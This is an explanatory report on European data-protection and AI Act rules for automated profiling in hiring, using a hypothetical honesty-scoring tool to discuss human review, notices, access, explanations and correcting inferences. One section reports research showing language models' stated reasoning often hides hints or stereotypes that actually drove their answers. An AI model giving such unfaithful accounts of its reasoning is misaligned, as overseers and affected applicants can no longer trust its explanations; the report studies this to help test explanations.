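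The reviewer's authority also matters under the AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address companies that add a human reviewer in the hope of avoiding the stricter rules. If the reviewer can't overturn the output, the system stays in the high-risk class.

Governance means the organisation remains responsible for the whole arrangement. The AP wants the organisation to write down its policy, involve reviewers in designing the system, train them, and keep testing whether the review works. Training should cover how often the software is wrong and which groups it flags more often, and should not present the software as infallible.

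In follow-up interviews with 13 professionals from the Joint Research Centre's study, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Telling reviewers to use their conscience may therefore do little if it conflicts with what their manager wants.

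### Reviewing one application

The guidance leaves organisations to design their own procedure. For the honesty tool, it could work like this:

1. The recruiter opens the application and the job description. The screen doesn't show the score or whether the tool flagged the applicant.
2. The recruiter records whether the answers contain evidence of dishonesty, evidence of honesty, or no clear evidence, and marks the relevant sentences.
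3. The screen then shows the score, any passages that the tool can identify as having lowered it, and a plain warning that only about one in four flags is right.
4. If something is unclear, the recruiter checks a reference or asks the applicant.
5. The recruiter clears the applicant or confirms the flag, and gives a reason in either case. Both choices take the same number of clicks.
6. If the recruiter is unsure, a colleague reads the application without seeing the first decision.

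The order of the first three steps matters most. Psychologists call this design cognitive forcing, because people have to form their own view before they see the machine's. Green, who is generally pessimistic about human oversight, lists it among the more promising ideas and cites two studies in which it helped.

Hiding the score won't work if recruiters know that every application in the pile was flagged, so the employer has to mix in applications that the tool didn't flag. Adding one for every flagged application doubles the work to about 2,233 hours. Adding only 670 takes about 112 extra hours, but 91% of the pile is still flagged, and recruiters will soon realise it. A compromise is to use an even mix for a few weeks, measure how much difference the mix makes, and decide whether it is worth the extra work.

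The AP points out that people can find requests for more information unpleasant, and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly. A reviewer can reasonably ask, "Could you tell us more about how your manager found out about the mistake?" without adding that the software doubts the applicant's honesty, which could alarm the applicant.

Ten minutes per application is only a starting point, which the employer should check in a trial. At that rate, six full-time recruiters would need almost five weeks. At one minute each, roughly what Wilson and colleagues' participants had for each qualified résumé, the work would take 112 hours in total. The employer could still say that a person reads every flagged application, but few reviewers would have time to check a reference.

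### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to count, and the AP suggests it as a starting point for further investigation. In the example, the recruiters clear 3,120 of 6,700 flagged applicants, which is 47%. Recruiters who decided at random could have the same rate, so it doesn't show that the review is independent.

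| Recruiters | Override rate | False flags left | Correct flags left | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 0% | 4,900 | 1,800 | 27% |
| Clear 47% at random | 47% | 2,618 | 962 | 27% |
| Recruiters in the example | 47% | 1,960 | 1,620 | 45% |
| Make no mistakes | 73% | 0 | 1,800 | 100% |

A low override rate doesn't prove that a review is bad either. If 95% of a better tool's flags were right, perfect reviewers would override only 5% of them. Experiments that measure automation bias by how often people agree with the AI have the same problem, because agreeing with correct advice isn't a bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures it this way for parole decisions.

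Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An employer worried about this might give its recruiters a quota of overrides, which would produce the second row of the table.

The rate is more useful for spotting changes. If it falls from 47% to 20% in two months while the tool and the applicants stay the same, the recruiters may be tired or under pressure. A large difference between two recruiters with similar applications is also worth investigating, although it doesn't show which of them is right.

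### Testing the reviewers

The AP's draft suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The employer could take 400 old applications that the tool scored above 80, split them randomly into two halves, and show recruiters one half without scores and the other with a false score of 12. If the recruiters reject 10% of the first half and 35% of the second, the false score has raised the rejection rate by about 25 percentage points. Because the split is random, the employer can measure this influence without knowing how honest any of the applicants were. It must make sure nobody acts on the false scores.

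Planted errors can't be the only test, since a recruiter who cleared everyone would catch them all. The employer also needs to know how often recruiters clear people whom the tool flagged correctly, and it can find out using the random sample of applicants that it lets through to measure the tool's errors. About 370 flagged applicants from that sample would include roughly 100 correct flags and 270 false ones. That is enough to distinguish recruiters who clear 60% of false flags from those who clear 40%, but not from those who clear 55%.

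Because recruiters record a judgement before they see the score, the employer can also test whether seeing it helps them. For the applicants in the sample, the employer can count how often a recruiter changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the score, and how often the reverse happened. If changes for the worse outnumber changes for the better, the employer should stop showing recruiters the score.

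*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies preparing for the AI Act, including whether more than one person oversees each case. Having a second recruiter read the 3,580 applications that the first would reject takes another 597 hours. If the second recruiter is just as good and makes mistakes unrelated to the first's, the employer rejects 784 people wrongly and 1,458 correctly, so 65% of rejections are right instead of 45%.

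The real improvement would probably be smaller, because reviewers' mistakes are usually related. If one recruiter finds a second-language writer's plain sentences evasive, the next may well too, so two recruiters can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows the employer which cases are doubtful and where its instructions are vague.

The AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software, as the Polish example suggests. An employer can reduce this risk by telling recruiters about the tests in advance, giving them their own results, and checking the flags they confirm as carefully as the flags they clear. If managers question recruiters only when they clear someone, recruiters will learn to confirm flags.

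### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green studied 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide, and that promising this oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable.

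Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from policing and criminal justice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessment tools, but typically in harmful ways, by detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing and by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies didn't reliably help. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

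Green also gives a reason to expect this. Organisations usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff do, at least in some respects. They then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. They also want consistency from the software and flexibility from the reviewer, without deciding which should take priority when the two conflict.

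Green's second claim is about who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to buy such an error-prone system. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation also warned against making individual reviewers responsible for errors caused by an organisation's choices, and said that having a reviewer can legitimise a system while making it less accountable (PPC Land, 2025).

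Green's remedy is to fix the software or stop using it. If policymakers trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they shouldn't count on the overrides to make it safe. In the hiring example, recruiters override nearly half of the flags. Green would conclude that the tool isn't fit for use, though the employer might present the overrides as proof that its review works.

### Better design, or proof before use

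The most direct reply to Green is that better-designed reviews might work. Green calls this an open empirical question, and the Jobindex study provides some newer evidence that people can improve on software's choices. It also suggests that reviewers may need relevant skills, enough information, and an alternative to the machine's suggestion. The employer can meet these needs, but it can't give the recruiters evidence of honesty that the applications don't contain.

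Another reply is that people may want a human involved even if the results are no better. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, calls human involvement a normative and political choice, which society might keep even if software could do the overseeing. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to have read their answers, but that person has to be able to reverse the rejection. An applicant gains very little from a recruiter who spends a minute on the file and is afraid to overturn the result.

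Green's evidence also doesn't show that removing the reviewers would help. In the example, removing them would add 2,940 wrongful rejections. Green's argument is much stronger against an employer that uses the promise of review to justify buying a poor tool.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, makes a more demanding proposal: organisations should have to prove that their oversight works before they use a system. It describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also gives examples of oversight succeeding, such as British child welfare experts correcting wrong advice. Since the same safeguard works in some places and fails in others, it makes sense to test each arrangement.

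Deciding what counts as a pass is difficult. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the technology, the people and the setting. A legal minimum, such as catching 80% of planted errors, would be arbitrary, and companies could meet it by planting obvious errors.

An employer can still compare its options without a universal standard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out goals, risks and outcomes for an AI system that rates recorded job interviews. The main risk is that the system judges some applicants less suitable than they are, and the outcomes include how well the people hired later do the job. For the honesty tool, the employer could compare three sets of decisions about applicants whose honesty it has assessed independently: those made by the tool alone, by recruiters who never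 see a score, and by recruiters who follow the full procedure. If recruiters with the tool wrongly reject as many honest applicants as recruiters without it, and identify no more dishonest ones, the employer has no reason to buy the tool.

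## Telling people what was inferred and how it was used

The rejection email in the hiring example doesn't mention that software gave the applicant's answers an honesty score of 14 out of 100, so the applicant has no reason to ask for the score or dispute it. The law addresses this with three duties, which apply at different times and let a person do different things.

| Duty | When it applies | What the applicant learns | What the applicant can do next |
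|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the employer uses the tool | That software will score their answers, why, and what a low score leads to | Object, or apply elsewhere |
| Access | Whenever they ask | The score of 14 and the other data the employer holds about them | Check the data and ask for a correction |
| Explanation | After a decision | How the employer got from their answers to a rejection | Decide whether to contest it, and on what grounds |

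An employer can meet one duty and fail another, for example by putting a careful notice on the application form but not giving applicants their scores. An applicant who obtains their score but doesn't know that the threshold is 20 can't tell that the score is why they were rejected.

### Notice before use

Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify people at the time it collects data from them, which includes the applicant's written answers. For data obtained from elsewhere, Article 14 generally allows up to a month to give notice. The honesty score falls under Article 14 because the Court of Justice applies that article to data an organisation generates itself.

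Both articles require the organisation to say who it is, why it wants the data, which legal ground it relies on, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them, and what rights the person has. If it makes solely automated decisions with significant effects, it must also say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences.

Failing to give notice is a breach in its own right. The campaign group noyb (2025) brought a case about someone who couldn't get an energy contract because of an automated credit rating by the Austrian agency KSV1870. The Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and, separately, that it hadn't told the person about the automated decision-making or its logic. The Dutch fine against Uber also covered both kinds of breach.

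Notice creates a problem for the honesty tool, because one attraction of reading values from text is that people don't know what the reader is looking for. Once applicants learn that software will score their story about a mistake for honesty, many will write a more flattering story. Article 14 has an exception where notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, but Article 13 doesn't, and the employer has to state its purpose when it collects the answers. An employer therefore can't lawfully score an ordinary application form with a tool that works only on people who don't know about it.

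The AI Act will add notice duties for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A separate paragraph, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, also covers job applicants, because it applies to anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions. Under the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also state the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and the person's right to an explanation.

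### Seeing the stored profile

Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation holds data about them and obtain a copy. The first copy is free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The right covers inferences as well as facts the person supplied, so the applicant can ask for the score of 14, any written description of their values, and the answers the tool based them on. The right applies whether or not a human reviewed the decision.

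A copy of the data may still be hard to use, because an entry such as "Honesty: 14" doesn't show which sentence the tool misread. Some systems store the supporting passage next to each inference, which makes errors much easier to find.

The Digital Omnibus would also make it easier to refuse access requests. Organisations can already refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The proposal would let them do the same if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also lower the standard of proof, since an organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.

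Some requests are abusive. For example, a person might ask for data in the hope that the company will miss the deadline, then offer to drop the matter for money. But people also have legitimate reasons for access that have little to do with data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a dental patient could get a free copy of his records even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. A rejected applicant who asks for a score to support a discrimination claim is in a similar position. Under the new wording, an employer could call that request abusive, and the applicant would have to argue about motives before seeing any data.

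The European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to the European trade union movement, objects to the change. Workers have particular reason to worry, because their employer usually holds the records they need in a dispute over pay or dismissal. A narrower rule could target people who demand money to withdraw a request, while leaving genuine legal claims unaffected.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

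In the leading case on explanations, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which didn't explain the refusal.

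An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to explain more or justify its refusal. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the scores the same method had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

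The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that people have a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An organisation that makes such a decision must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how it got the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the organisation must give one even if its system is complicated.

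A formula alone fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must be intelligible because people need to understand why a decision went against them before they can use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give their point of view or contest the decision. If the honesty tool ran on a language model, the employer could give the applicant all of the model's billions of numerical settings without revealing which sentence counted against them.

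However, simple explanations are easier to make up. The expert wanted the formula and other scores disclosed because CK had good reason to doubt what the agency had told her. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK could use her right of access to check the data about her, and the agency had to explain why the result it gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal. But people given only a short explanation often can't tell whether it is true, so someone with access to the system has to check.

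The Court's ruling on trade secrets made such checks possible. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion, because a national law can't settle every case in advance.

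### The follow-up order

Austria's Federal Administrative Court had suspended a similar case, brought by a different complainant, to wait for this ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes the court's decision of 28 May 2025. In 2018, a credit agency had answered the complainant's access request with three pages and denied making automated decisions. It emerged only during the court proceedings that the agency had sent businesses a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, which meant very good creditworthiness.

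The court rejected the agency's trade secret defence because the agency hadn't said which information was secret or submitted it for assessment, despite repeated requests. It gave the agency four weeks to explain how it had used the person's data. It also found purpose descriptions such as "providing credit information" too vague because they didn't show which data served which purpose.

The order came more than six years after the December 2018 complaint. An explanation that takes that long comes too late to help an applicant get the job, even if the complaint succeeds.

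### Proving that there was a decision

The right to an explanation is also limited to decisions that were actually made, which matters most when one company makes the profile and another uses it. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court thought he was entitled to an explanation because a poor score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned the judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made such a decision about him.

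This fits the wording of the GDPR, but it can leave people unable to get an explanation. The credit agency must explain its score only after they show that it influenced a decision, and they may need information from the agency to find out whether it did.

German courts have disagreed about who has to prove that a business relied heavily on a score. The OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, put the burden on the affected person and noted that credit agencies can't see how their customers make decisions either. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the LG Bayreuth, a lower court, presumed that a business that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless the evidence shows otherwise. The presumption seems fairer, because a business has little reason to keep buying scores it ignores, and the affected person can't inspect the files of the business or the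 credit agency.

Applicants in the hiring example at least know when an employer has rejected them. But if the vendor keeps its own honesty scores and sells them to other employers, applicants may not know which rejections involved a score.

### Explanations after a human review

A meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22, which can also weaken the right to an explanation. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to other decisions. In the last section's example, recruiters read the flagged applications and rejected 3,580 people. Although the honesty tool's flags determined which applications they read, the employer could argue that the recruiters made the decisions and that it therefore doesn't have to explain the tool's logic to anyone.

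Article 86 of the AI Act covers this situation. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer would therefore have to explain what the tool contributed and why the recruiter confirmed the flag.

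Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Before the Act passed, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one. Most clearly, Article 86 adds coverage of decisions that a human has reviewed.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. It starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the EU's recent amendments didn't expressly postpone it. But the amendments did postpone the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the requirements for systems such as hiring tools start on 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article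 86 already applies, but the employer could reply that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk until the definition takes effect.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on the article. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that organisations should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and should promptly give reasons if they think no explanation is due. BEUC also wants explanations to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to the authorities.

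Explaining all 3,580 rejections would take the employer about 298 hours at five minutes each, compared with 15 hours if it gave explanations only on request and one rejected applicant in twenty asked. But the recruiters already record a reason for each rejection, so much of the work is done. If applicants have to ask, those who don't suspect that software was involved won't get an explanation.

### California and Australia

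From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decision-making technology will require a notice before use and an answer when someone asks about a decision. The rules apply to significant decisions, including employment decisions, and Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* notes that the rules expressly cover profiling.

According to Red Clover Advisors' *Navigating New ADMT Requirements in the CCPA Regulations*, the notice must state the specific purpose, describe how the technology works, and explain how to opt out or ask for more information. If someone asks, the business must explain the logic clearly enough for them to understand how the technology processed their data, and tell them how it used the output to reach the decision. It may withhold trade secrets and, unlike C-203/22, the rules don't require it to submit them to a regulator first.

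California also differs from Article 86 in that its rules, including their notice and explanation duties, do not apply to the honesty tool if a human review meets the state's three conditions for human involvement.

From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations' privacy policies to cover computer programs that use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also applies to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so an employer can't avoid it merely by having recruiters make the final choice. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved, and distinguish decisions that a program makes alone from those it only contributes to.

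A privacy policy describes an organisation's general practices. It could tell an applicant that the employer uses software to screen written answers, but the new duty doesn't require anyone to explain why that applicant scored 14. Australians can separately request the personal information an organisation holds about them. The new duty is probably more useful to journalists and unions, who can compare many companies' policies, than to someone who has just been rejected.

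### Had the answer been different

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how different data about them would have changed the result. A lender might write, "If your monthly income had been €300 higher, we would have approved the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 to explain decisions without revealing how the software works. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice suggested that such information could be transparent enough for a credit profile.

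To find a counterfactual for the honesty tool, the employer looks for the smallest change to an answer that raises the score to the threshold. If *x* is the original answer, *x′* a changed version, *f* the tool's score and *d* a measure of how different two texts are, the task is to

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 20

The employer has to choose *d*, which is easy for two incomes but hard for two texts. Suppose an applicant describes finding €50 missing from a till, and the employer tries three changes to the description.

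| Change to the answer | New score (originally 14) |
|---|---|
| Delete the 12-word sentence about waiting a week to tell the manager | 23 |
| Correct the spelling of four words | 21 |
| Add 60 words about the layout of the shop | 22 |

Any of these changes would have prevented the flag. If the employer mentions only the first, the tool appears to judge conduct, and the applicant may accept the rejection. The second change is the smallest, and it shows that the tool also penalises poor spelling. Spelling has little to do with honesty, and penalising it might disadvantage people writing in their second language. An operator can therefore mislead someone with a true counterfactual. It should report the smallest change it found, along with any change that would have prevented the flag without altering the meaning of the text.

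Counterfactuals also describe the tool rather than the person. "Without this sentence, you would have scored 23" doesn't show that the sentence is evidence of dishonesty. Someone who admits waiting a week may be more honest than someone who leaves it out. If applicants share the explanation online, later applicants will leave out the admission, and the score will be even less informative to the employer.

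After a human review, the software's counterfactual explains only part of the decision. The recruiter might have rejected the applicant anyway because of a poor reference. In that case, the employer also needs to give the recruiter's reason and shouldn't suggest that a score of 23 would have led to a job.

### Reasons written by a language model

If a language model scores the answers, the employer can ask it to explain why it gave a 14. The explanation will be fluent, but its reasons may not be what determined the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what led to the output.

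In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, which made the models choose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. It also justified answers based on social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotypes. This is a serious concern for profiles, because a model's explanation could point to an applicant's wording when the model had reacted to signs of their gender or nationality.

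Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but not reliably. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

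Companies have since replaced these models, so an employer can't use the percentages to predict how a tool bought in December 2026 will behave. Planted hints are also easier to study than the many small cues in a job application. But the experiments show that a convincing explanation isn't enough evidence of how a model reached its answer. Such explanations can still persuade people, as when the participant in *AI and My Values* doubted his own answer after reading the model's reasoning.

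The employer can test the explanations by changing the text. It could take 200 flagged applications, delete the sentence that the explanation cites for each low score, and score them again. For comparison, it would also score a copy of each original with a different sentence of similar length deleted. If deleting the cited sentence raises the score by nine points on average and deleting the other one raises it by one, the explanations identify sentences that affect the score. If the increases are nine and eight, the cited sentences matter little more than the others. The test can't show that an explanation is complete, because the score may also depend on something the explanation omits, such as the applicant's spelling.

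An employer shouldn't send applicants explanations that fail the test. Case C-203/22 requires an account of the procedure the organisation actually applied, and a merely plausible explanation from the model doesn't meet that requirement.

### Two notices for job applicants

The employer could put this notice at the bottom of its application form:

> We use innovative technology, including AI, to give every candidate a fair and efficient experience. We may process your data for recruitment and related purposes. By applying, you agree to our privacy policy.

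It fails because it doesn't tell applicants that software will score their answers for honesty, or that a low score could keep them from getting the job. "Recruitment and related purposes" could cover almost anything. The last sentence doesn't fix this, because the employer must still inform applicants even if they agree to a policy.

Suppose instead that the employer limits the tool to cashiers, has recruiters review every flag, and has good enough evidence to justify using it. It could show applicants this notice just above the box where they write their answers:

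> Software will score your three answers from 0 to 100 to estimate how much you value honesty. We use the score because our cashiers handle money without supervision, and our legal ground is our legitimate interest in choosing people we can trust with it. If you score below 20, a recruiter will read your application and decide whether to reject you. If you score 20 or more, you will continue to the normal selection process. The software uses only the text of your answers. Spelling mistakes and short answers can lower the score. About three in four low scores are wrong, so the recruiter makes an independent judgement before seeing your score. [Vendor] calculates the score for us, and nobody else receives it. We delete your answers and score six months after we fill the job. You have the right to object to the scoring. You can also ask for a copy of your data, a correction, deletion, limits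 on how we use your data, or an explanation of our decision. To use any of these rights, you can write to [employer's name, address and data protection contact]. You can also complain to [data protection authority].

This notice tells applicants what the employer infers about them, why, from which data, and with what result. The employer keeps the score for six months because an applicant can't check or dispute a score that no longer exists. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets six months as the usual minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs, once the duty to keep them applies.

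An employer may not want to admit that three in four low scores are wrong or that spelling affects the scores. The GDPR doesn't expressly require the notice to include an error rate, but without one applicants could easily overestimate the tool's accuracy. An employer that finds these facts too embarrassing to publish should fix the tool or stop using it.

The notice still can't explain a particular rejection, so a rejected applicant needs a second message. It might say that the tool scored their answers 14, that correcting four spelling mistakes would have raised the score to 21, and that the recruiter confirmed the flag because of the week's delay in telling the manager. The applicant could then reply that the manager was in hospital that week.

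## Letting people correct and shape their own profile

The applicant who waited a week to report the missing €50 can tell the employer that the manager was in hospital, and the employer can easily add this to the file. It is harder to say what should happen to the honesty score of 14. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to rectification, so they can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The applicant could correct a wrong date of birth by showing a passport, but no document shows how much someone values honesty, so the applicant can't prove that 14 is wrong or say which number should replace it.

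### Three immigration files and an exam script

The Court of Justice dealt with an early version of this problem in *YS and Others* (2014). Three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which a case worker had analysed their legal position. The Court ruled that the facts in the document, such as an applicant's name, religion and language, were personal data, but the legal analysis wasn't. It reasoned partly that applicants can check facts and have them corrected, but can't do the same with an analysis. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, called this restriction wrong and wanted the GDPR, then still in draft, to reverse it.

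Three years later, the Court took a wider view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for his script. The institute refused, and the Irish data protection commissioner declined to investigate. The Court ruled that Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts.

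This didn't entitle Nowak to a better mark. The Court explained that whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. An exam measures what a candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers show what the candidate didn't know, so a candidate can't use data protection law to correct them afterwards. But a candidate could ask for a correction if the institute had mixed up two scripts, lost part of one, or recorded comments that didn't reflect the examiner's evaluation.

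Applied to the honesty tool, *Nowak* settles some complaints and leaves the most important one open.

| Applicant's complaint | Can the applicant have it corrected? |
|---|---|
| "You scored someone else's answers under my name" | Yes |
| "My third answer is missing" | Yes |
| "The tool calculated 41, but your database has 14" | Yes |
| "I want to fix the spelling in my answer" | Probably not, because the file accurately records what the applicant wrote |
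| "I value honesty far more than 14 suggests" | Disputed |

### Whether an opinion can be inaccurate

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, under *Nowak* people can correct errors in the record of an assessment, but not the assessment itself. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) illustrates this limit with a job applicant who agrees that an employer has recorded their work history correctly but denies that it shows poor integrity. A right to correct the record would not help this applicant, because the record contains no mistake.

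Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that the GDPR already covers such a dispute. They divide an opinion into the facts it starts from and the "interpretative framework" that turns those facts into a new, probable fact. Nearly everyone accepts that the starting facts have to be accurate. Some legal scholars think the rest of an opinion can't be accurate or inaccurate because it doesn't describe an objective reality, but the two reply that people routinely trust some frameworks more than others. A doctor's diagnosis is more reliable than a layperson's, and a doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using a method too unreliable for the purpose. The GDPR requires data to be accurate enough for their purpose, not perfectly accurate, so a court could judge the method without knowing the patient's true condition.

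This approach would help the applicant because the dispute would be about the tool's error rates rather than the applicant's character. About three in four flags are wrong, so the method is hardly accurate enough for rejecting people. *Nowak* doesn't rule this approach out. The Court gave its list of correctable errors as examples, and a value score differs from an exam result because its stated purpose is to estimate something about the person beyond the text they wrote.

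Even if the applicant wins this argument, nobody knows whether the right score is 35 or 80. The employer can't honestly replace 14 with either number, so it should delete the score or mark it as disputed and add the applicant's statement. Article 16 expressly allows people to complete their data with a supplementary statement.

The employer should also store the score as an estimate, with its source. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a case from the European Court of Human Rights, *Khelili v. Switzerland*, in which police recorded a woman as a prostitute because of business cards they found on her. This inference turned out to be wrong. If a record doesn't show where such a label came from, any other agency that reads it will assume it is a fact. "Low honesty" in an applicant's file could mislead a sister company in the same way.

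### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data because existing law gives people weaker rights over them than over data they supplied. Rectification works when someone can verify the inference, for instance by asking the person whether an income estimate is right. It works badly for a subjective label such as "high-risk borrower" or a prediction that someone will default within five years.

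They therefore propose a new right, which would cover inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, as well as inferences that are hard to verify but play a part in important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to explain:

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data
- why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose
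- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable and supply more information. Unlike Article 22, the right would apply even if a human made the final decision.

The honesty tool would clearly fall under this right, and the employer would struggle to give the third explanation. A rejected applicant currently has to find out that the tool exists, obtain the score and challenge a method they can't examine. Under the proposal, the employer would have to produce its evidence before scoring anyone. The idea has some precedent in German law, which from 2010 required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, though that provision is no longer in force. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* derives a similar duty from India's constitutional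 right to privacy.

*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) objects that "reasonable" may be a subjective test and that companies should be free to make even unreasonable business inferences, as long as they don't violate people's rights. It instead proposes a right to negotiate with a human, which would also require the company to explain enough to make the negotiation meaningful.

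The objection has some force against the first two explanations, since people will disagree about which data an employer may acceptably use. It has much less force against the third, because a tester can measure how often a tool is wrong. Negotiation is also a poor substitute for a single applicant when the employer has 100,000 to choose from. But the right Wachter and Mittelstadt propose wouldn't guarantee a different result either. They want companies to stay free to evaluate people, so an employer could listen to the challenge and leave the score at 14.

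### Twenty employees check their profiles

An operator can let people review their profiles whatever the law requires, and one experiment shows in detail what people do when given the chance. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) studied 20 employees of a large organisation in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*. The ASPECT software builds a profile of how someone communicates so that an AI agent can write messages on their behalf. It doesn't measure values, but it raises the same problem of software describing a person from their own words.

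Each participant exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. A language model searched the messages for examples of each of 23 characteristics, such as humour or talkativeness. It then used these examples to rate the person from 1 to 5 on the 92 statements of an established questionnaire, such as "I always have a lot to say", and wrote a short reason for each rating. Participants rated themselves on the same statements before they saw the results.

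The model's rating matched the participant's exactly in 23.8% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its average error was 1.39 points, while random guesses would be off by an average of 1.2 to 2 points, depending on the participant's answer. The model was better at ranking statements by how well they fitted a person, with an average rank correlation of 0.39 within each person's answers.

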